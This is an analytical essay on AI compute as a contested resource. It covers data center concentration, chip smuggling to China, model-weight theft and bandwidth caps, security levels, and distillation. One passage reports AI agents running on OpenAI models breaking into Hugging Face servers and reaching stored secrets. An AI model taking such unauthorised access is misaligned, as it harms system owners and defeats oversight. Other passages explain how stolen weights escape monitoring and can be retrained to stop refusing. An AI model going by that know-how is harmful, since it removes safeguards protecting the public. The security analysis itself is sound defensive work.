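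Future campuses will be larger, but it's easy to overestimate how much larger. A Modern War Institute article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars lists an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a proposed campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station. Epoch AI lists only projects where construction has started and completion looks likely, and the largest of these, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

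### What pulls compute together and what spreads it out

Electricity is probably the main reason companies build data centers where they do. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modeled the returns on data center projects and found that getting power quickly matters more than energy prices or tax breaks.

Construction costs suggest why. By Epoch AI's estimate, a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking and $12 billion on buildings, land and utility works. If building on a huge scale cut the $12 billion by a tenth, it would save $1.2 billion. If the servers lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $430 million a month, so three months of waiting for electricity with the servers already bought would wipe out the saving. A developer who has found a large supply of power therefore has good reason to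 install as many chips there as it can run. The builders of Colossus 2 put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests they may have done so to get faster approval.

Training also favors large sites. When thousands of chips train one model, each typically works on its own share of the data, and the chips then have to combine their results before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the results come to two terabytes. A long-distance link that carries ten terabits a second needs 1.6 seconds to send them. That would make a ten-second step 16% longer, unless the chips can do something useful while they wait. Inside one campus, engineers can add many more links at much lower cost.

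Companies are finding ways around this limit. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, by measuredai, reports that Meta once emptied five of its data center buildings to assemble a single cluster of 129,000 H100 chips. Meta's next step is to train one model across several regions. If this works well, owners will depend less on any single campus and more on the fiber between campuses.

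Most AI work doesn't need a giant site. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, many of which can run on smaller clusters, rather than to final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of the total. Unlike training, serving users favors spreading chips across many places, because people get faster answers from a nearby data center and each request needs only a small group of chips. Local grids also limit concentration, because once a region has no more power to offer, or a long queue for connections, the next data center has to go somewhere else.

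### Many sites under one owner

Ownership of AI computing is much more concentrated than its location. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and that is more than the ten largest sites combined. Only one of those ten sites was Google's in March 2026. The company had 17 sites running or under construction, from Oregon to Ohio, most of moderate size. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

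| Unit | Share of world AI compute | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 3.4% | March 2026 |
| Ten largest sites | 16% | March 2026 |
| Largest owner (Google) | About 25% | Early 2026 |
| Five largest American owners | 71% | End of 2025 |
| Sites in the United States | Almost 75% | May 2025 |

The row that matters depends on who is trying to capture the compute. An armed group that storms one campus gets at most 3.4% of the world's compute. To get 16%, it would have to storm ten campuses at once, nine of them in the United States. A government with legal authority over the five companies can reach most of the 71% by giving orders to their executives. An intruder who took over the software that manages one company's whole fleet might also reach many sites at once, depending on how well the company had separated them. Counting sites therefore understates how easily a government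 could take control of compute, though it is a better guide to what soldiers or rebels could do.

The ownership figures are less exact than they appear, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to whichever company appears to control them, while outside investors jointly own some of these data centers and others serve as collateral for loans. The owner is also often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI's share was 10% to 15% of the world's working supply, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half.

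If someone seized Colossus 2, SpaceXAI would lose the chips and the rent, and Anthropic would lose the computing capacity it rents there. The loss to "the owner" in Ross's arithmetic would therefore fall on at least two companies, and Anthropic might suffer more than SpaceXAI.

The national shares are even rougher estimates. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the American share at almost three-quarters in May 2025. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* tallied 482 known clusters and put the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%. Such tallies include only clusters that researchers know about and can locate. Chinese sites are also hard to measure once found. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that in November 2026, a revision to the assumed mix of chips at Huawei's Wuhu site cut its estimated compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents.

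### Near and far from the capital

Le Billon linked point-source resources near the center of power to coups, and distant ones to secession. Someone who controlled Washington and its suburbs would directly control very little of the country's AI compute. Northern Virginia, just across the Potomac from Washington, has the world's densest cluster of data centers, but most of them do ordinary cloud computing, and the largest AI sites are elsewhere. Epoch AI tracks seven AI sites in Virginia and 15 in Texas. One of the Virginia sites, STACK Infrastructure's NVA02, held about 61,000 H100-equivalents in February 2026, 4% of what Colossus 2 holds now.

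American AI computing is moving further from the capital. Developers plan to put 67% of new data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to the Modern War Institute article. But these places are hardly distant by Le Billon's political measure, since people in rural Texas or Indiana vote in national elections and serve in the army, and no armed movement claims their land.

The nearest match to a distant resource is Inner Mongolia, a Chinese border region with a large ethnic minority. It is one of eight national hubs in the government's "East Data, West Computing" program, which moves data processing to less developed inland regions, as China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026) reports. So far the known AI sites there are small. Huawei's data center at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*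 (2026), or roughly a twentieth of Colossus 2.

In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia to inspect progress on a state-led national computing network (Trivium China, *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout*, 2026). The choice of Inner Mongolia is some evidence that the Chinese government considers its hold on the region secure, because a government would be unlikely to build in a region it expected to lose.

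The Gulf is different, because the states are small and the planned sites are close to the rulers. Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 that Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use, would reach 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028, more than any site in the world has today. Le Billon's scheme predicts fights for control of the state when a point-source resource is near the capital, and this one would be beside the capital of a monarchy. So far the most immediate danger has come from abroad, with Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain.

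Distance from the capital seems to matter only where it weakens a government's control, as it did in Bougainville and Biafra. None of the five largest AI sites is in a place like that, so I don't expect distance to predict much within the United States, and probably not within China either.

Distance matters more when the chips and the government that protects their owner are in different countries. The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, had about 473 megawatts of capacity in Epoch AI's autumn figures, the most of any tracked site outside the United States. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, but they think Beijing could use diplomatic pressure during a regional war to deny American companies access to data centers there. American users would then lose their computing even though Malaysia kept full control of its territory.

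Vogt and Kollars call data centers "key terrain", a military term for ground that gives a marked advantage to whichever side holds it. Their main evidence is the Iranian strikes, which disrupted banks and payment platforms but gave Iran no computing capacity. This supports only the weaker claim that data centers are targets. Their Taiwan scenario fits the term better. Companies are building AI data centers in the south, away from the ports and the approaches to Taipei where most analysts expect an invasion to concentrate, and they suggest that Chinese forces might try to seize these centers intact. China also claims Taiwan as its own territory, so a war would put firm control of the ground in doubt.

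## AI chips as goods that can be stolen and smuggled

Most of what makes a data center campus valuable can be carried away by truck. Servers and networking equipment make up about two-thirds of a new campus's cost, and they arrive on pallets and could be removed the same way. How attractive they are to a thief depends on their value relative to their weight, who will buy them, and whether there is an easier way to get them than stealing.

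### Value by weight

Brent crude cost $95.50 a barrel on 2 December 2026 (Pan, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*, 2026), and gold reached $3,732.70 an ounce the next day (Kitco, *Gold and silver rally as weak services hiring offsets resilient U.S. growth*, 2026). Coltan, the ore of the metal tantalum, sold for $220 to $235 a pound in September (Yicai Global, *AI Demand, African Supply Disruptions Send Tantalum Prices Higher*). By convention, traders quote that price per pound of tantalum oxide, which makes up only 25% to 40% of the African ore grade described in Shanghai Metals Market's *Announcement on the Addition of New Price Point* (2026).

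The figures for AI hardware involve more guesswork. The rack is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, at the $7.8 million given earlier and an assumed weight of two tonnes. An accelerator module is a single AI processor with its memory, on a small board that plugs into a server. Its price here is a server's price divided by the number of chips inside, which is too high because it includes the rest of the server. The cases collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply about $25,000 per H100 at the maker's price. In China, one smuggler handled a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per H100, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Rough diamonds vary too much in quality to have a single price, so $100 a carat is a round assumption.

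| Good | Price | Weight | Value per kilogram | Weight of $1 million worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | $95.50 a barrel | About 136 kg a barrel | $0.70 | 1,400 tonnes |
| Coltan | $220–235 per pound of oxide | Ore is 25–40% oxide | $120–210 | 5–8 tonnes |
| AI server rack | $7.8 million | 2 tonnes (assumed) | $3,900 | 260 kg, if anyone could divide it |
| AI accelerator module (H100) | $25,000 from the maker, $50,000 in China | 2 kg (assumed) | $12,500–25,000 | 40–80 kg |
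| Gold | $3,732.70 a troy ounce | 31.1 g an ounce | $120,000 | 8 kg |
| Rough diamonds | $100 a carat (assumed) | 0.2 g a carat | $500,000 | 2 kg |

The ranking by value per kilogram would change only if the guesses were badly wrong. Even if the 72 main processors accounted for the whole price of the Vera Rubin rack and each weighed two kilograms, they would be worth $54,000 a kilogram, less than half as much as gold. Diamonds would fall below gold only at less than $24 a carat, a price consistent with low-quality industrial stones.

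A courier could carry $1 million worth of diamonds in a jacket, or the same value of gold in a backpack. AI chip modules worth that much would fill a few suitcases, and moving a whole rack takes a forklift. But chips are still valuable enough for their weight to ship by air. If air freight cost $10 a kilogram, it would add about a quarter of 1% to the cost of a rack but make crude oil 15 times as expensive.

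Weight also affects how smugglers conceal the goods. They can hide diamonds from customs officers altogether, but pallets of servers usually have to pass in plain view, so smugglers lie about the contents and destination.

### Diversion by buyers and middlemen

Most of the recorded traffic runs to China, because the United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips there. In the largest case, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with diverting servers made by a company that Epoch AI identifies as Supermicro. One of them was a co-founder of the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

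1. Brokers found customers in China.
2. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and falsely claimed that it would use them itself.
3. The manufacturer shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to the buyer.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. To deceive auditors, the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them.

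Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion represents roughly 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 per chip. If each server held eight chips and weighed 150 kilograms, the $510 million shipment contained about 2,000 servers and weighed about 300 tonnes, or two to three loads for a large cargo plane.

A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million wired from China helped fund the scheme. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that warehouse workers replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. Other smugglers have labeled shipments as tea or toys, CNAS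 notes.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan accused nine people, including a senior NVIDIA manager, of illegally selling 130 servers built around the company's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story. In October, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, a Californian whom prosecutors accuse of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

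NVIDIA long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang also spoke publicly for the first time about NVIDIA's concerns over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had not wanted NVIDIA to look into some of the chips at its data centers. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Bloomberg had reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, while NVIDIA's own inventory found about 86,000, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained NVIDIA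 itself had complied with export controls.

### How much gets through

The trade seems to have grown very quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would be smuggled into China in 2023, mostly by independent entrepreneurs. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures are about 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025.

These totals depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The true total would be about 350,000 if they cover 80% of the smuggling, and 2.8 million if they cover 10%. Epoch AI discounts the weaker allegations and combines the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000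 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and close to the capacity in March 2026 of New Carlisle, then the world's largest campus.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

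### Why a ban raises the price

Export controls raise the price of chips in China much as prohibition raises the price of drugs. Buyers can't order from the maker, so they have to pay someone to take the legal risk. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. In one case, servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another the price rose only from $180 million to $230 million.

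A markup determines how many seizures a smuggler can survive. Suppose a smuggler buys chips at the maker's price, loses a share *p* of them to the authorities, and sells the rest at *m* times what they cost. Ignoring other expenses, the smuggler breaks even when

*m*(1 − *p*) = 1

or *p* = 1 − 1/*m*. At a markup of 1.5, the smuggler can lose a third of the chips, and at a markup of 2, half of them. Stricter enforcement raises *p*, but it also makes chips scarcer and so tends to raise *m*, which is a familiar problem in drug policy.

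The markup on smuggled chips also changes with export rules. In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between then and July, when the government lifted the restriction. Demand for smuggled chips then seemed to fall. The markup doesn't appear in every market, as the same newspaper found in September 2024 that NVIDIA's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

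On Ross's measure of legality, AI chips are legal in most of the world but contraband on the way to China. Once they arrive, they are legal again because China doesn't forbid their sale. Dealers there can advertise them openly, unlike heroin dealers, who have to hide from the police at both ends of the route. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

Ross's prediction that illegal goods favor rebels, because governments fear sanctions, mostly doesn't apply to chips. The buyers are largely companies, and an FBI official alleges that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware to the Chinese government. Buying adds little risk for a government that the controls already target.

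### What limits resale

Stolen hardware is worth its full price only to someone who can run it. The H100 modules in large servers need a matching circuit board that holds eight of them and won't plug into an ordinary computer. The 72 processors in a Vera Rubin rack are even harder to use separately, because they share liquid cooling and a network built into the cabinet. A thief who pulled out a dozen modules would need a buyer with the right boards, pumps and switches, or one who wanted spare parts. This is probably one reason so many recorded cases involve complete servers. Among sellers who stated their stock on the Chinese marketplaces that CNAS searched, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips each on average, while those selling separate cards had about 400.

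Serial numbers are another obstacle, because a manufacturer that knows which units are missing can refuse to repair them, honor their warranties or provide software support. It may also be able to check a chip's location or disable it remotely. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told the House science committee that some smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. One broker's order for 2,400 H100s was so large that NVIDIA sent staff to make sure the customer had installed the equipment properly. But chips still work without the manufacturer's support, and a buyer with thousands of them can use some for parts.

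Chips also lose value in storage. If a $7.8 million rack loses its value evenly over five years, it loses $130,000 a month, and it could lose value faster because the price of a given AI capability is falling. A rebel group can bury gold and dig it up after the war, but it would have to sell a warehouse full of chips quickly, probably at a discount.

These limits reduce what a thief would get, but they have not stopped smuggling. They affect a middleman less, because his servers come complete, in their original boxes and with a real invoice. The Vera Rubin generation may be harder to smuggle than the eight-chip servers in these cases, because its smallest complete unit is a two-tonne cabinet that needs liquid cooling.

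### Diversion and armed looting

Diversion takes no force. The middleman pays for the chips, so in Ross's arithmetic the owner, here the manufacturer, loses nothing or even gains, and the captor's profit is the markup minus expenses. The damage is to the American government's policy. In an armed raid, the owner would lose the full cost of the hardware. If the raiders could get it to China, they might even sell it for more than the owner had paid, which rarely happens with looted oil or diamonds.

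Robbers have raided a working data center at least once. In 2007, masked men attacked the night manager of a Chicago site run by the hosting company C I Host and took at least 20 ordinary servers, The Register reported. None of the AI chip cases described here involved an armed raid, and all the known diversion cases in Epoch AI's study went through middlemen. But Epoch AI was looking for exports to China, so it could have missed chips looted from an AI site and sold elsewhere.

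Raiders using a truck with a 20-tonne load could take ten Vera Rubin racks worth $78 million. Colossus 2 holds about $32 billion worth of servers and networking equipment, based on Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, so emptying the site would take more than 400 such loads. Raiders would also have to disconnect the coolant and power lines without wrecking the racks, then drive away while police across the country looked for them. A shipment on the road or in a warehouse is an easier target because it is already packed and has fewer guards.

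Coltan shows that value by weight alone explains little about which goods armed groups seize. The armed group M23 has occupied the Rubaya mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo since April 2024. These mines produce about 15% of the world's coltan, according to the campaign group Global Witness in allAfrica's *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (2026). allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026) reports that Global Witness researchers have been tracing more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled ore. At September's prices that ore would be worth $240 million to $420 million, less than the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025. Much of the tantalum extracted from coltan ends up in capacitors, and one of NVIDIA's GB200 servers uses 3,000 to 5,000 of them. M23 controls a source of this raw material by force, though the ore is worth at most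 $210 a kilogram, while the people who divert finished servers, worth many times more, use purchase orders and false labels. M23 holds ground where the state is weak, and its ore can be sold without boards, cooling or software.

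## Stealing model weights by copying them

Model weights are even easier to carry than diamonds, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte of them. Stealing them also differs from stealing diamonds because the thief only makes a copy, so the owner can go on serving customers. Weights differ from oil too, because a thief can use them without holding territory, and nobody can stop that use by blocking a pipeline.

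The file is what economists call non-rival, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. But much of the income from it depends on few others having the same model. Cournot's textbook model of competition gives a rough idea of how fast that income shrinks as sellers are added. With *n* identical sellers and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, each seller earns 4/(*n* + 1)² of what a single seller would.

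| Sellers with the same model | Profit of each | Profit of all together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 44 | 89 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | 11 | 56 |
| 10 | 3 | 33 |

If one thief enters the market, the owner loses 56 and the thief gains 44. If the two cut prices down to the cost of running the model, the owner loses 100 and the thief gains nothing. Either way, the gap between them changes by 100. A thief who uses the copy secretly and sells nothing may cost the owner nothing. What the thief does after the theft determines how much of the value the thief captures and how much the thief merely denies to the owner.

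A thief would struggle to resell the file at full value, because a buyer can expect the thief to sell more copies. If only one copy were sold, it would be worth up to 25 to the buyer, the profit of each of three sellers. But after the first sale, the thief gains by selling another copy, which brings in 16 and costs only 9 in lost profit. The first buyer will therefore offer much less than 25. Real owners would probably lose less than the table shows, because they also have loyal customers, their own chips and newer models in preparation.

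### How long a copy takes

RAND (2024) put the weights of leading models at terabytes and expected them to grow. A model with *P* parameters, stored at *b* bytes each, takes

*t* = 8*Pb*/*r*

seconds to send over a link that carries *r* bits a second, since a byte is eight bits. A trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte.

| Outgoing rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
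| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Limiting outgoing bandwidth slows the theft of a large weights file even after an intruder has broken in. A thief who could copy the file in one night at a gigabit per second would need three months at a megabit per second, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and called them preliminary. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying weights, and the company expects to lower the limits over time.

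A cap still has to let the model's answers out. Suppose a site serves 100,000 people at once and sends each of them 50 tokens a second. A token is a piece of a word, about four bytes of text, so the answers total 160 megabits a second, enough to carry a terabyte in 14 hours. A cap just above normal traffic would therefore give little protection by itself. If monitoring also caught anyone who diverted more than 1% of the flow, copying a terabyte undetected would take 58 days. Caps should work best for models that few people use, such as those a laboratory keeps for its own research.

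Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose hardware-enforced caps on data transfer. Their draft keeps the weights in sealed-off parts of the network called weight enclaves, each inside a single facility. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. This conflicts with training one model across several sites. A trillion-parameter model might exchange two terabytes at each training step, which would take six months at 1 megabit per second, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules. Owners may therefore have to choose between spreading training over many campuses, which makes any one of them less worth seizing, and keeping it in one place, which makes the weights harder to steal.

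### Which thieves the defenses are meant to stop

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of theft, from stolen passwords and bribes to armed break-ins and military takeovers. They defined five security levels based on which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
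| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The experts judged eight of the 38 methods to be infeasible for the first three groups but feasible for states. They agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can do, so the upper levels are less well supported.

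Anthropic's 2025 protections include more than 100 controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights. They are mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers outside governments, which corresponds roughly to SL3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said that laboratories don't publish which security level they have reached and that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

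Nobody seems to think SL5 is close. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough against such an opponent, and they note that the security features of current AI chips fall short. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further, arguing for government involvement on the grounds that SL5 needs measures far beyond what private firms can provide. A firm pays for each extra layer of security, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, calls for a national program to close the gap.

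An incident in 2026 gives some reason to worry about even the lower levels. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into 41 servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, which in computing usually means passwords and keys. Those aren't weights, but RAND lists exposed credentials as one route to weights.

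The levels fit badly when the captor is a government with legal power over the laboratory or a force that holds the building. RAND assumed a foreign state working in secret, and warned that companies would have a much harder time if their own government's intelligence services operated against them at home. A government with legal power over a laboratory might not need to steal the weights, because it could order the company to hand over a copy. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chipmakers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Soldiers who seized a data center with its machines still running might therefore get the weights as well as the chips, unless the staff had erased the encryption keys.

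### Two leaks

RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model, and perhaps two. In 2023 Meta shared LLaMA, a language model, with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed close to the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

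The weights had already gone to outsiders in both cases, so the leaks didn't require breaking into the developer's systems. Neither leaker is known to have earned anything. By posting the weights, they gave up any chance of selling them and ended the owner's exclusive control. In the terms used for oil and diamonds, this is closer to denial than to capture. But the owner may not have lost much, since Meta chose to give away the weights of LLaMA's successor a few months later.

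A quieter theft could easily have gone unnoticed. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never hears of the vast majority of well-funded state attacks, so a lack of later cases would be weak evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model.

### What a thief still needs

RAND names only two requirements for running stolen weights: enough chips and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND cites a cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run it. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

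An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. At the prices in the smuggling cases, those 16 chips would cost about $400,000 from the maker and $800,000 in China. Two servers are enough for a small team of analysts or hackers. A service for millions of people would need a data center, engineers to keep it running, and customers willing to rely on a stolen product. By Ross's measure of legality, the weights would be contraband almost anywhere the owner could sue.

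| Captor | Chance of getting the weights | Means of running them | Most likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Best, especially against defenses built for criminals | Chips and engineers at home | Spying, military use, help for its own AI companies |
| Rival company | Moderate, mainly through insiders | Already has both | Lessons for its own models, since open sale invites lawsuits |
| Criminal group | Moderate against weak defenses | Can rent or buy a few servers | Ransom, or sale to a state or company |
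| Rebel group | Poor | Little or none | Resale, if it can find a buyer |

A ransom works less well for weights than for a pipeline. After paying, a pipeline owner can see whether the oil flows, but the owner of stolen weights can't check that the thief has deleted every copy. A thief who has been paid once also has a strong incentive to demand payment again. The owner should therefore offer much less than the weights are worth, or nothing.

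Rebels have the least reason to steal model weights. An armed group that wants an AI model for propaganda or planning can download one whose developer gives the weights away, without needing hackers or a buyer. In the diamond trade, by contrast, rebels mined the stones because nobody was giving them away.

### How fast stolen weights lose value

The price a thief can charge for a stolen model depends on what else is on the market, and the alternatives are getting cheaper very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year when an ability is new and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later,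 it cost 0.04 cents.

Suppose a thief can sell the stolen model's output for $10 per million tokens and spends $3 on running it. If the market price falls 13-fold a year and the running cost stays the same, the price after *t* years is 10 × 13^(−*t*). It reaches $3 when

*t* = ln(10/3)/ln 13 ≈ 0.47

or about five and a half months. After that, every sale loses money. Adding up the margin over those months shows how much a delay costs.

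| Time between the start of the theft and the first sale | Share of the possible profit that is left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 month | 62% |
| 2 months | 35% |
| 3 months | 17% |
| 5.6 months | 0% |

A bandwidth cap of 1 megabit per second would thus cost this thief more than four-fifths of the profit, even if nobody noticed the copying. Even without a delay, the thief's total profit would equal only about 2.3 months of profit at the first day's rate. To recover the $1 billion budget of the attacker in the SL5 draft, the thief would need an initial profit of about $5.3 billion a year.

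The exact figures are very uncertain. The thief's running costs would also fall as chips and software improved, which would lengthen the selling period, but the steeper early decline would shorten it. Roodman and Bye used tests of mathematics, science and games, but prices for long, open-ended work may fall more slowly. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

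Free models also limit what a thief can charge for stolen weights. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A buyer of stolen weights therefore pays for at most a year's head start over people who wait for a free model. The owner's newer models also undercut the thief. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. He thinks free models threaten the leading companies less than it appears, because those companies' newer models also get cheaper at any given level of ability.

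### Imitation as a substitute for theft

Someone who wants a model's abilities can often get many of them without the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but disputes arise when the model belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid it.

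In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from the models since late 2024, partly by sharing premium subscriptions and using middlemen who hide where requests come from. In the agencies' view, distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and makes their models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

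These are one government's allegations, and some of the details don't clearly support them. The list of models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The list might cover later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory also mentions that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool to write its own software, which is the tool's intended use, whether or not MiniMax was allowed to have it.

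Imitation still makes economic sense. If output costs $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens cost $200,000. They take up about 40 gigabytes, or 4% of the terabyte file, and leave through the same channel as every other customer's answers, so a bandwidth cap doesn't stop them. The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts and to alter answers subtly so that they are worth less as training data. As when middlemen buy chips for China, the owner is paid at first and loses only later, when a cheaper competitor appears.

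But the imitator still needs a model of its own to train and the chips to train it on, and the result usually falls short of the original. Distillation can also copy only what the owner lets customers see. A laboratory's unreleased models, or abilities that the public version refuses to use, are available only to someone with access to the weights. As distillation gets easier, I expect that those who still steal weights will be after these models and abilities.

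### Buyers who do not need a profit

The case for worrying about theft rests mostly on uses of stolen weights other than the sales discussed above. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the example of a model that, if stolen, could help a malicious actor produce weapons of mass destruction. A thief who runs the weights privately escapes the filters and monitoring around the public version, and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Someone who wants the model to help build such weapons doesn't care that matching its test score will cost a thirteenth as much next year. A spy agency might need the model for only three months if that was long enough to find the software flaws it needed to get into its targets, and the secrets it took would keep their value long after the model was obsolete.

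The ceiling set by free models is also less reassuring here. If an open model with the same dangerous ability appears within a year, guarding the weights delays the danger by at most a year. That year could still matter a great deal to people repairing software or preparing for an outbreak. The lag may also be longer for dangerous abilities, because the estimate comes from general tests and developers of open models can leave hazardous material out of the training data.

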